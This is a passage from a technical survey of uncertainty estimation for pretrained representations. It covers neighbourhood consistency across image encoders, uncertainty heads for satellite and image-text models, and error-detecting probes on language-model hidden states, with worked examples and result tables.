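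The concentration also affects how much the encoder learns from each picture. In the nivMF experiments, a low concentration made a picture's similarities to the different classes more alike, and Kirchhof reports that confident pictures had a greater influence on training. Recall@1 improved even though the test used only the centres. He attributes the improvement to the lower weight of poor or mislabelled pictures. This helps training, but it means that the concentration is partly a learning weight.

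*UDF-GMA* (2025), a method for assessing infants' movements, describes the extreme case as a "shortcut", in which a model raises its predicted variance, making the loss less sensitive, and ignores difficult data. It adds a penalty on large variances to prevent this. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, add a term with the opposite effect, which pulls each distribution towards an even spread over the sphere. Their method classified at least as accurately as ordinary contrastive learning. Both terms change the overall width of the distributions, but neither distinguishes blurred photographs from mislabelled ones.

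Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale*, found a related effect in a method that gives a vMF distribution to each class, but not to each picture. A class's concentration described how varied the class was, but it also changed the boundaries between classes and the size of the training updates. Removing most of this effect raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8% on frozen representations of iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, but lowered it slightly on some versions of CIFAR-10.

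Some methods use the length of the representation vector, before it is scaled to the sphere, instead of predicting κ separately. The nivMF paper and the CIFAR-10H experiment both did this. Kirchhof later warned that vector length may be a by-product of ordinary classifier training, which would make it weak evidence that the encoder has learned about ambiguity. In the 2023 test, MCInfoNCE used a separate small network for κ. Kirchhof attributes its poor result on ViT-Medium to the gradients for the centres, which were orders of magnitude stronger than those for κ. In the synthetic experiments, it worked better to train the centres first, then freeze them and train only the concentrations.

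## Uncertainty from the stability of an input's neighbours

A third approach is to find the known pictures nearest to a new picture and check whether the same ones remain nearest when the encoder changes. This works with ordinary encoders as they are, whereas loss prediction requires training a head and a probabilistic representation requires an encoder that predicts a spread. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed this method for a group of separately trained encoders in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*. Park and colleagues later extended it to a single encoder.

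### Reliability as average performance

The score is meant to predict how useful a representation will be. Let T be a set of downstream tasks, and let Perf_t(x) measure how well models built on the representation of x perform on x in task t. Park and colleagues define the reliability of that representation as the average

Reli(x) = (1/|T|) Σ_{t∈T} Perf_t(x).

For classification, their main measure of performance is the negative Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If a classifier gives a photograph of a wren an 80% probability of wren and 20% of dunnock, the Brier score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the performance is −0.08. When there are several encoders, they average the classifiers' probabilities before computing the score.

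R-AUROC treats each neighbour as either right or wrong, whereas this definition is graded because a misplaced picture may not harm every task. Computing the average requires labels for every task, so the nature reserve would need an estimate based on the representations alone.

### Earlier measures for a single encoder

Ardeshir and Azizan (2022), in *Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning*, had already tried to make such an estimate from one frozen encoder. They tested three measures:

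- **Variation:** Crop, recolour or otherwise alter the picture several times, and add up the variances of the resulting vectors over all dimensions.
- **Density:** Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the representations of the training pictures, and compute its density at the new picture.
- **Consistency:** Fit the same mixture only to training pictures whose nearest neighbours mostly share their label.

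The table shows AUROCs for an encoder trained without labels on the familiar dataset. The last column uses the entropy of a classifier trained afterwards, which requires downstream labels.

| Task | Variation | Density | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find mistakes on CIFAR-10 | 0.652 | 0.702 | 0.883 |
| Find mistakes on CIFAR-100 | 0.647 | 0.559 | 0.816 |
| Tell house numbers (SVHN) from CIFAR-10 | 0.393 | 0.960 | 0.890 |
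| Tell birds (CUB-200-2011) from CIFAR-10 | 0.766 | 0.590 | 0.689 |

Variation did worse than chance on the house numbers, because their vectors moved less than those of familiar pictures. Ardeshir and Azizan suggest that the encoder places all house numbers close together, so altering one hardly moves its vector. Density detected them almost perfectly but was poor at detecting mistakes on CIFAR-100. Consistency requires labels and added little. With an encoder trained on labels, consistency detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.808 on CIFAR-10 and 0.720 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.805 and 0.735 for density.

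### Why the vectors of two encoders cannot be compared directly

The distance between two encoders' vectors for the same picture can be misleading, even in two dimensions. Suppose encoder 2 produces the same vectors as encoder 1, but rotated by 90 degrees.

| Photograph | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wren | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Typical dunnock | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New photograph | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

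The two vectors for the new photograph are 1.41 apart, as far as the typical wren is from the typical dunnock. A classifier for encoder 1 can subtract the second coordinate from the first and answer "wren" if the result is positive. A classifier for encoder 2 can add the two coordinates instead. Both classifiers get 0.2 for the new photograph, and they agree on every other picture too. Park and colleagues prove that the variance between encoders can be arbitrarily close to the maximum the space allows even when the best classifiers built on those encoders make identical predictions for every task.

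Conversely, a third encoder might place the new photograph at (0.8, 0.6), exactly where encoder 1 does, but place the dunnocks around (1, 0). The same vector would then lead to a different answer.

Real encoders have this problem. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) compared ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed, and measured how much of the variation in a single coordinate reappeared under a new seed. On CIFAR-100 images the share was 0.003. It rose to 0.813 after they aligned the spaces with a rotation or reflection fitted on separate images. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) adds that independently trained encoders may also differ by a shift or uneven stretching, which no rotation can undo.

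One solution is to describe each picture by its relation to shared reference pictures. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) uses cosine similarities to these references, which it calls "anchors". In the example, the new photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the typical wren and 0.6 to the typical dunnock under both encoders.

Park and colleagues record only which reference pictures are nearest and discard the distances. Later evidence from Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) supports this choice. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they corrected similarity measures for the effects of network size and found that networks for different kinds of data still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were.

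### Neighbourhood consistency

The method, called neighbourhood consistency (NC), needs M encoders and a set of unlabelled reference pictures:

1. Compute the representation of every reference picture under each encoder.
2. For a new picture x, find its k nearest reference pictures under each encoder. Call the set for encoder i Nᵢ(x).
3. For each pair of encoders, divide the number of reference pictures in both sets by the number in at least one of them. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity.
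4. Add the ratios and divide by M²:

NC(x) = (1/M²) Σ_{i<j} |Nᵢ(x) ∩ Nⱼ(x)| / |Nᵢ(x) ∪ Nⱼ(x)|.

A high NC(x) indicates a reliable representation, so −NC(x) can serve as the uncertainty score. Suppose the reserve has three encoders and eight numbered reference pictures, and uses k = 3.

| Photograph | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 | Encoder 3 | Sum of ratios | NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp wren | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 | 0.22 |
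| Blurred bird | 1, 2, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 6, 8 | 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.04 |

For the sharp wren, encoders 1 and 2 share two pictures out of four, which gives 0.5. The highest possible NC with three encoders is 3/9, or 0.33, because the formula counts each pair once but divides by M². This doesn't affect the ranking.

Park and colleagues also consider the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared pictures by k, and state that it ranks pictures in the same order as the Jaccard similarity. This isn't always true with more than two encoders. Suppose that k is 3 and that, for one picture, two of three encoders agree completely and the third shares nothing with them, while for another picture the pairs of encoders share two, one and one neighbours. The Jaccard similarities add up to 1 for the first picture and 0.9 for the second, but the overlap coefficients add up to 1 and 1.33,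 which reverses the order.

If k is too small, all the neighbours may have unreliable representations, and if it is too large, some will be too far from the new picture to be informative about it. In the experiments, about 100 neighbours out of 5,000 reference pictures worked best. k should probably be larger for a larger reference set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) explains that neighbour overlap depends on k relative to the number of inputs, and reports that the overlap between vision and language models collapses if the number of inputs grows while k stays fixed.

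### What a shared neighbour guarantees

Suppose some reference picture r lies within a distance ε of x under every encoder. Suppose also that the downstream models are Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that moving a vector by some distance changes the prediction by at most L times that distance. Then, for any downstream task, the variance of the predictions for x across the encoders satisfies

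Var(x) ≤ (√2 · L · ε + σᵣ)²,

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the predictions for r. With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σᵣ = 0.05, the standard deviation for x is at most about 0.19. The proof uses r as a bridge. Under each encoder, the prediction for x is close to the one for r, and the predictions for r are close to each other, so the predictions for x can't differ much either.

The theorem requires a close neighbour, but the algorithm takes the k nearest neighbours, however distant they are. If the reference set contains gulls but no terns, all the encoders may return the same gulls as a tern's nearest neighbours. NC is then high, but ε is large, so the guarantee is weak.

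Park and colleagues also prove a partial converse. It assumes that predictions for the reference pictures differ by at most σ between encoders, and that moving a vector changes the prediction by at least m times the distance, as well as at most L times. If x then has no reference picture within

ε′ = (L · ε + 2σ) / m

under all encoders, at least one of two things must be true. Either x is out-of-distribution, with no reference picture within ε under any encoder, or x is unreliable, in the sense that two encoders lead to predictions that differ by more than σ. A low NC therefore doesn't reveal whether a photograph is unfamiliar or merely hard to place.

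The lower limit m is a strong assumption. Park and colleagues give linear classifiers as an example that satisfies it, but no such m exists for a linear classifier that reduces the 512 numbers of a ResNet-18 representation to two, because it gives many different vectors the same output. For instance, a wren might have different neighbours under two encoders because one represents the background more strongly. The species classifiers could still agree if they don't use the background, and the low NC would be a false alarm.

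### Results with ten encoders

Park and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 encoders with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, three methods that use no labels. For each combination of method, architecture and dataset, they trained ten encoders from different random seeds. They then froze the encoders and trained a linear classifier for every pair of classes. With ten classes, this makes 45 tasks, and each picture's class appears in nine of them.

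They compared NC with three baselines: the distance to the nearest reference picture, the length of the vector, and the variance of the vectors across encoders. The table shows each score's rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with reliability for ResNet-18, using the Brier score. Kendall's τ is the share of picture pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The signs of the baselines are set so that a useful score correlates positively with reliability.

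| Training data → test data | Method | NC | Nearest distance | Vector length | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| | BYOL | 0.18 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| | MoCo | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| | BYOL | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| | MoCo | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
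| TinyImageNet → STL-10 | SimCLR | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| | BYOL | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| | MoCo | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

The variance across encoders was mostly misleading, as one would expect from the rotation argument. The nearest distance had a negative score in every test with BYOL encoders trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so a user who relied on it in those tests would have tended to keep the worse representations.

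NC's correlation was positive throughout these tests but much weaker on new datasets. Across both architectures, τ was between 0.17 and 0.37 when the encoder had trained on the same dataset and between 0.01 and 0.16 after transfer. A τ of 0.16 means that the two rankings agree on about 58% of pairs. After transfer, vector length was often as good as NC. Park and colleagues suggest that vector length detects out-of-distribution pictures, which are also more likely to be unreliable.

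The paper describes NC's correlation as positive in all settings, but its additional tests with ordinary ten-class classifiers contain two small exceptions. For BYOL encoders transferred to STL-10, the correlation with the Brier score was −0.003 with ResNet-18 and −0.023 with ResNet-50.

### One encoder with noise in its weights

Training ten encoders takes a lot of compute, and someone who downloads a model usually gets only one. The MIT News article *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* lists the compute requirement as a limitation of the original method. Two encoders were often enough to beat the baselines, but training two still doubles the compute needed for pretraining.

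The extended method, perturbation-based neighbourhood consistency (PNC), makes copies of one encoder, adds Gaussian noise to all their weights, and computes NC across the copies. Park and colleagues motivate this with the observation that networks tend to generalize better when small changes to their weights have little effect on their outputs. That observation concerns whole networks, so applying it to individual pictures is a heuristic.

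If the noise is too weak, the copies are nearly identical and every picture keeps its neighbours. If it is too strong, the neighbours become random. All pictures get nearly the same score in both cases, so Park and colleagues try 21 noise levels, from 0.00001 to 1, and choose the one at which the scores of the pretraining pictures vary most. This requires no labels. Choosing the level using downstream labels usually gave only slightly better results, such as a correlation of 0.29 instead of 0.28 for SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The largest differences were with BYOL, where the correlation on STL-10 was 0.09 with labels and 0.04 without, also with ResNet-18.

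In the SimCLR test on CIFAR-10, PNC scored 0.28, higher than the nearest distance (0.21) and vector length (0.22). With MoCo and ResNet-50, PNC scored 0.27, lower than the nearest distance (0.31) and vector length (0.29). A variant that adds noise only along directions that strongly affect the training loss did better on familiar data. After transfer, it did better with ResNet-50 but worse with ResNet-18.

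PNC avoids further training, but it takes a lot of compute to run. Every new photograph has to pass through about ten copies of the encoder, while an uncertainty head needs only one pass. Testing 21 noise levels with ten copies and 5,000 reference pictures takes about a million passes before any new photograph is processed. The user also needs the encoder's weights, which rules out models available only through an online service.

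### When all encoders make the same mistake

Suppose most wrens in the training data sit on stone walls, and every encoder has learned to rely on the wall. A dunnock on a stone wall then has the same wrens as neighbours under every encoder. Its NC is as high as possible, and every classifier may label it a wren with high confidence. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only how much the predictions vary, not how wrong they are.

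Ten encoders that differ only in their random seed are especially prone to this, since they share their data, architecture and training method. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that such ensembles of classifiers capture the part of epistemic uncertainty that comes from randomness in training. This part appears to be the largest, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from what all the networks failed to learn from the same data.

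Park and colleagues also measured performance by the entropy of the predictions, which reflects confidence regardless of whether the answer is right. NC correlated more highly with entropy than with the Brier score in every test. For BYOL with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, grouped into 20 broad classes, the correlation was 0.44 with entropy and 0.07 with the Brier score. Some of the gap is expected because individual labels add randomness to the Brier score, but confident shared mistakes would also widen it.

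Using encoders from different developers would probably help, though perhaps less than their number suggests. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about images and found their errors so correlated that the models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same errors as each other. Both studies compared answers, and image encoders' neighbours may behave differently. But any check based on agreement can miss shared errors because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, errors that are consistent with each other leave no contradiction to find.

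Protein language models turn protein sequences into vectors. Bromberg Lab's *Random Neighbor Score* estimates the uncertainty of these vectors without comparing encoders. It is the share of a protein's nearest neighbours that are artificial sequences with no biological meaning. Emory University (2026) reports that representations rated as poor by this score often failed to capture meaningful biology. The score can expose a mistake that every encoder makes, but only if the mistake places the protein among the artificial sequences. A protein misplaced among real proteins of the wrong family would still look certain.

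## Transfer to satellite images, image-text models and language models

Almost all the tests so far used photographs of animals, objects and scenes. Researchers have since tried pretrained uncertainty scores on satellite images, on models that match pictures with captions, and on language models. The scores transferred to some new data in each case, but failed on other data where the underlying representations still worked.

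### Satellite images

Kondylatos and colleagues trained uncertainty heads for satellite images with the ranking form of loss prediction, using frozen Vision Transformers of four sizes. One upstream dataset, BigEarthNet, covers Europe at 10 metres per pixel and has labels for 19 types of land cover. The other, Flair, contains aerial images of France at 20 centimetres per pixel. For comparison, they used the encoders and heads that Kirchhof and colleagues had pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

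They tested each head on both of these datasets and on four others.

| Dataset | Task | Region | Metres per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLRSNet | Labelling scenes (60 classes) | Worldwide | 0.1 to 10 |
| Woody | Outlining tree species | Chile | 0.5 |
| Waititu | Outlining invasive tree species | New Zealand | 0.5 |
| MARIDA | Outlining marine debris | Coasts worldwide | 10 |

They compared each image's labels with its nearest neighbour's, using the lenient rule (one shared class), the strict rule (all classes shared) and the proportion of matching classes. For datasets with a label for every pixel, one of the measures compares the share of each class in the two images:

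agreement = 1 − √( ½ Σₖ (√pₖ − √qₖ)² ),

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of class k. If one image is half forest and half water and the other is all forest, the agreement is about 0.46. As with AUROC, a CPA of 0.5 is chance.

The heads pretrained on satellite and aerial images beat both chance and the ImageNet heads on nearly every dataset and measure. The main exception was under the lenient rule, which left few errors to rank. Kondylatos and colleagues plot the transfer results without exact values, but they report numbers for BigEarthNet heads tested on BigEarthNet.

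| Encoder | Neighbours correct (strict rule) | CPA (strict rule) | Average proportion of matching classes | CPA (proportion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.526 | 0.657 | 0.796 | 0.607 |
| ViT-Small | 0.592 | 0.646 | 0.827 | 0.596 |
| ViT-Base | 0.664 | 0.616 | 0.857 | 0.569 |
| ViT-Large | 0.716 | 0.607 | 0.880 | 0.575 |

The scores are only moderately better than chance, even on familiar data. Larger encoders retrieved better neighbours but mostly had a lower CPA, although each encoder's scores rank a different set of errors.

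Kondylatos and colleagues attribute the poor uncertainty scores to the ImageNet heads alone, because the ImageNet encoders found neighbours about as well as the satellite encoders did. This is plausible, but the models being compared differed in both encoder and head. An ImageNet encoder could group land types well and still lose the details needed to estimate uncertainty. Training a satellite head on the frozen ImageNet encoder would separate the two explanations.

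Geography and subject mattered less than one might expect. The Flair heads, trained only on images of France, gave the best scores on the Chilean and New Zealand datasets. Heads trained on images of land worked about as well on images of the sea. Merging BigEarthNet's 19 classes into five broad ones did not generally lower scores, and usually raised them for the two smaller encoders.

The resolution of the training images mattered more. Kondylatos and colleagues shrank the BigEarthNet images from 120 pixels across (about 10 metres per pixel) to 60, 30 and 16 pixels (about 20, 40 and 75 metres per pixel). Training at full resolution gave the best scores on the four datasets with finer detail. For BigEarthNet and MARIDA, 60 or 30 pixels were enough, but 16 pixels worsened the scores on nearly every measure.

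Shrinking the training images also lowered the upstream classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from about 74% to 60%. This alone could explain the weaker heads, but a second experiment suggests that the match between training and test resolution also matters in itself. When Kondylatos and colleagues shrank the Flair test images instead, the advantage of high-resolution training gradually declined and was gone at one eighth of the original resolution. Below that, the heads trained on coarser images did better.

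The satellite heads were also useful for real tasks. In most of the discard tests, the task model's average loss fell as the most uncertain images were removed. The exception was Flair, where the ImageNet head did best. Kondylatos and colleagues then replaced each image's average pixel loss with its highest pixel loss, and the satellite heads did almost perfectly. They chose this measure after the first had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than the others. It still shows why one number per image can be too coarse when only a small part of the image is uncertain.

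As with photographs, the scores mostly reflected defects in the image. The Flair heads rated BigEarthNet images with heavy cloud, shadow or snow as more uncertain than clean ones, but the ImageNet heads did not. A BigEarthNet head gave its lowest uncertainties to MARIDA, although open sea is very different from the land the head was trained on.

### Why one caption fits many pictures

CLIP and SigLIP are image-text models with one encoder for pictures and another for text. Training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, so a user can search for pictures by typing a description. Suppose the nature reserve searches its archive for "a bird", which fits half the pictures, and then for "a wren on a red feeder", which fits two. The model turns each caption into a single vector of length 1 and returns the picture with the most similar vector. The user can't tell from the form of the vector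 that hundreds of other pictures would have fit the first caption equally well.

A probabilistic representation can express uncertainty through its spread. Some models, such as ProLIP, learn the distributions while training the encoders. ProbVLM adds them to a frozen model by training a small network to turn each vector into a generalized Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails can be heavy or light. It uses the distribution's width as the uncertainty score. AsymVLM does something similar with distributions on the sphere, including the von Mises-Fisher distribution.

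These distributions have only one peak. The caption "a crane" fits both a bird and a building machine, so its distribution has to cover everything between the two groups of pictures. *GeoFlowVLM* avoids this restriction by learning the joint distribution of picture and caption vectors from a million web pairs. Its network learns to move random points on the sphere, step by step, to where real vectors lie. This method, flow matching, can produce distributions with several peaks. A setting controls whether the network generates each of the two vectors, holds it fixed or ignores it. The same network can therefore estimate how common a picture i is in general, p(i), and how common it is among pictures that fit a caption t, p(i | t).

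The uncertainty of a caption is

u(t) = −E[ log p(i | t) − log p(i) ],

where E is the average over pictures drawn from p(i | t). In practice, the method uses eight draws. Suppose an archive has 1,000 equally common pictures. If a caption fits 500 of them equally well, its score is −log(1000/500), or −0.69. If it fits only two, the score is −log(1000/2), or −6.21. A caption that fits everything scores 0, the highest possible value.

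### Detecting errors in picture searches

To test the scores, *GeoFlowVLM* sorts a dataset's captions by uncertainty, divides them into ten equal groups and computes Recall@1 in each. The table shows the rank correlation between a group's uncertainty and its Recall@1. The ideal value is −1, which means Recall@1 falls from each group to the next more uncertain one.

| Dataset | ProbVLM (CLIP) | AsymVLM (CLIP) | GeoFlowVLM (CLIP) | ProbVLM (SigLIP) | AsymVLM (SigLIP) | GeoFlowVLM (SigLIP) |
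|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.98 | −0.95 |
| MS-COCO | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.71 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | −0.50 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −0.92 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.82 | +0.31 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.99 |

On Flickr30k and MS-COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, only the picture that originally came with the caption counts as correct, so a vague caption can fail even when the search returns a suitable picture. The simpler methods did about as well as GeoFlowVLM on these datasets. On the bird and flower datasets, any picture of the right species counts as correct. GeoFlowVLM had a clear advantage there with CLIP, but little or none with SigLIP.

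It was weaker in the other direction, when the model had to find the caption for a picture. With CLIP on Flickr30k, its correlation was −0.52, compared with −0.86 for ProbVLM. Still, it was the only method with a negative correlation in all sixteen combinations of model, dataset and direction.

A strong correlation here is easier to achieve than a high R-AUROC, so these results are less impressive than they look beside an R-AUROC of 0.6. Averaging over a tenth of the captions removes most of the randomness in single searches. A score would also reach a correlation of −1 if Recall@1 fell at every step, even if it fell only from 0.61 in the first group to 0.60 in the last.

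A second score estimates epistemic uncertainty when the model classifies a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a wren". The score is high if the picture is unusual, or if such pictures rarely occur with the chosen caption. To test it, *GeoFlowVLM* rejects the most uncertain 90% of pictures and measures accuracy on the rest. In all ten tests, accuracy was higher with this score than with REPVLM, which does not use the link between picture and caption, but only by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. On ImageNet with SigLIP, ProbVLM did better than both, with 83.5% accuracy compared with 81.0% for GeoFlowVLM.

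Language models have a similar problem with questions that have several good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) rewrote the same questions to have either one valid answer or several, and tested 16 uncertainty methods that do not use a model's internal vectors. It measured how much rejecting uncertain answers helped, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. Every method's average score fell when several answers were valid. The average for a method that asks the model to state its confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. A model that knows five desert animals may name a different one each time it is asked, and a method based on consistency would count this variation as ignorance.

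### Reading a language model's hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a vector for every token. These vectors, called hidden states, can serve as the representation e(x). A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts, for example, whether the model's answer is wrong.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest possible probes. They took the hidden state h at the end of a question, before the model had produced any of its answer. They then averaged the hidden states of questions that the model went on to answer correctly, and did the same for those it got wrong. If w is the difference between the two averages and m is their midpoint, the score is

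s(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖.

A higher score means that a correct answer is more likely, so −s(h) can serve as the uncertainty score. The probe was trained only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The table shows the probe's AUROC on new TriviaQA questions and on five other tasks. GSM8K consists of multi-step math word problems.

| Language model | TriviaQA (same task) | Simple arithmetic | Countries of cities | Birth years | Olympic medals | GSM8K |
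|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.858 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.847 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.782 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.844 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.578 |

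The trivia probe transferred well to most factual questions but was close to chance on GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may be separate signals. But the same probe did well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty may lie in reasoning over several steps. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the hidden states do contain useful information about these problems, but in a different direction from the one the trivia probe uses.

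They also trained a classifier on the text of the question, encoded by a different model, instead of on the hidden states. For Llama 3.1 8B, this classifier did better than the probe on TriviaQA (0.852) but worse on birth years (0.630) and cities (0.663). It had probably learned which kinds of trivia question are hard, which was less useful for the other two sets of questions.

The loss from changing tasks also varied by probe in *TriLens* (2026), which trained three probes on each of four benchmarks and tested them on all four. The average AUROC fell from 0.907 on the benchmark used for training to 0.848 on the others for the best probe, from 0.825 to 0.738 for the second-best, and from 0.778 to 0.678 for SAPLMA, an early probe of hidden states.

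Even tasks with the same name can differ between datasets. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs with errors marked, and tested them on another dataset, HaluEval. The AUROC on HaluEval was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, which was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than for RAGTruth's summaries.

A transferred probe can also do worse than chance. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports an AUROC above 0.95 for probes tested on the kind of falsehood they were trained on. But a probe trained on a special kind of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of statement, so it usually ranked false statements as more truthful than true ones.

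### Removing shortcuts from the training data

A probe can learn something that happens to accompany errors in one dataset. If a model's wrong answers to trivia questions tend to be long, for example, the probe may detect length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. Their probe predicts whether the added word is appropriate, meaning "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. All four combinations of a correct or wrong answer with "True" or "False" are equally common in training, so neither the answer nor the added word alone is enough to predict the label.

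They trained this probe and an ordinary one on TriviaQA and tested both on HaluEval and on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects.

| Language model | Probe | TriviaQA (same task) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| | With added word | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| | With added word | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
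| Qwen 2.5 3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |
| | With added word | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |

For Gemma and Llama, the new probe was worse than the ordinary probe on the original task but better on both new tasks, as one would expect if the ordinary probe had relied on shortcuts. However, the two probes used hidden states from different positions in the text, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

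The added word also doesn't remove shortcuts as completely as Bhandari and colleagues state. Suppose 80% of short answers are correct and 80% of long ones are wrong. A probe that accepts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones would be right 80% of the time without any information about correctness. Their main probe, a small neural network, can learn this combination. A linear probe can't combine length and word in this way by itself, so the best linear probe's AUROC of 0.703 on HaluEval with Gemma is better evidence that the hidden states contain a transferable signal.

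### Pretrained uncertainty heads

Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, built larger uncertainty heads that users can download for several popular language models. Each head has about 10 million parameters and checks individual claims within a long answer. For training data, the researchers had the language model write biographies, then had GPT-4o split these into claims and label each one as supported or not.

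The heads take the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the attention weights as input, not hidden states. The attention weights describe how strongly the model draws on each of the last few tokens. In a test on new biographies, these inputs gave an AUPR of 0.642, compared with 0.582 for hidden states alone and 0.589 for all of them combined. Shelmanov and colleagues explain that hidden states contain a lot of information about the particular subject, so a head trained on them quickly overfits.

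The next table shows the AUPR for detecting unsupported claims made by Mistral 7B. CCP computes a score from token probabilities without training, and SAPLMA uses hidden states.

| Subject | Random score | CCP | SAPLMA | Uncertainty head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (same task) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
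| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

Part of the drop from 0.66 occurs because errors are rarer in the other subjects, which lowers AUPR. The head covers 52% of the distance from a random score to a perfect one on biographies, and 25% to 41% on the other subjects. Its performance therefore drops considerably when the subject changes, but it still beats CCP on all of them. A head trained on English biographies with a different model, Gemma 2 9B, also beat the untrained scores on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German.

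GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test claims. If its labels contain systematic mistakes, a head that has learned to reproduce them will look better than it is. The tasks are also quite similar across subjects, since every prompt is a request for factual text about something famous.

### Moving a probe to another language model

A probe trained on one model's hidden states generally doesn't work on another's. *CHORD* (2026) tested this with three language models whose hidden states have the same number of dimensions. Three kinds of detector worked well on the model they were trained on, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on the others. Park and colleagues described the same problem for image encoders, whose coordinates have no shared meaning across encoders.

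*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) appears to contradict this. Its detector had an average AUROC of 0.808 on text from language models left out of training, compared with 0.840 for familiar ones. But one of the models left out was GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public, so the detector can't have depended on them. Changing the dataset lowered the AUROC more, to 0.744 when the detector was trained on PsiloQA and tested on RAGTruth, and to 0.634 the other way round.

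### When the representation transfers but the score does not

The same failure occurs with satellite images, trivia probes and image-text models. The representation still contains the information a user needs, but the features that accompanied errors in training no longer accompany errors in the new data.

*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ViLU, a head trained to predict CLIP's mistakes on ImageNet, with MCM, a score computed directly from CLIP's similarities without training. ImageNet-R contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-C contains artificially damaged photographs.

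| Test data | CLIP's accuracy | AUROC of ViLU | AUROC of MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (same data) | 66.7% | 0.895 | 0.808 |
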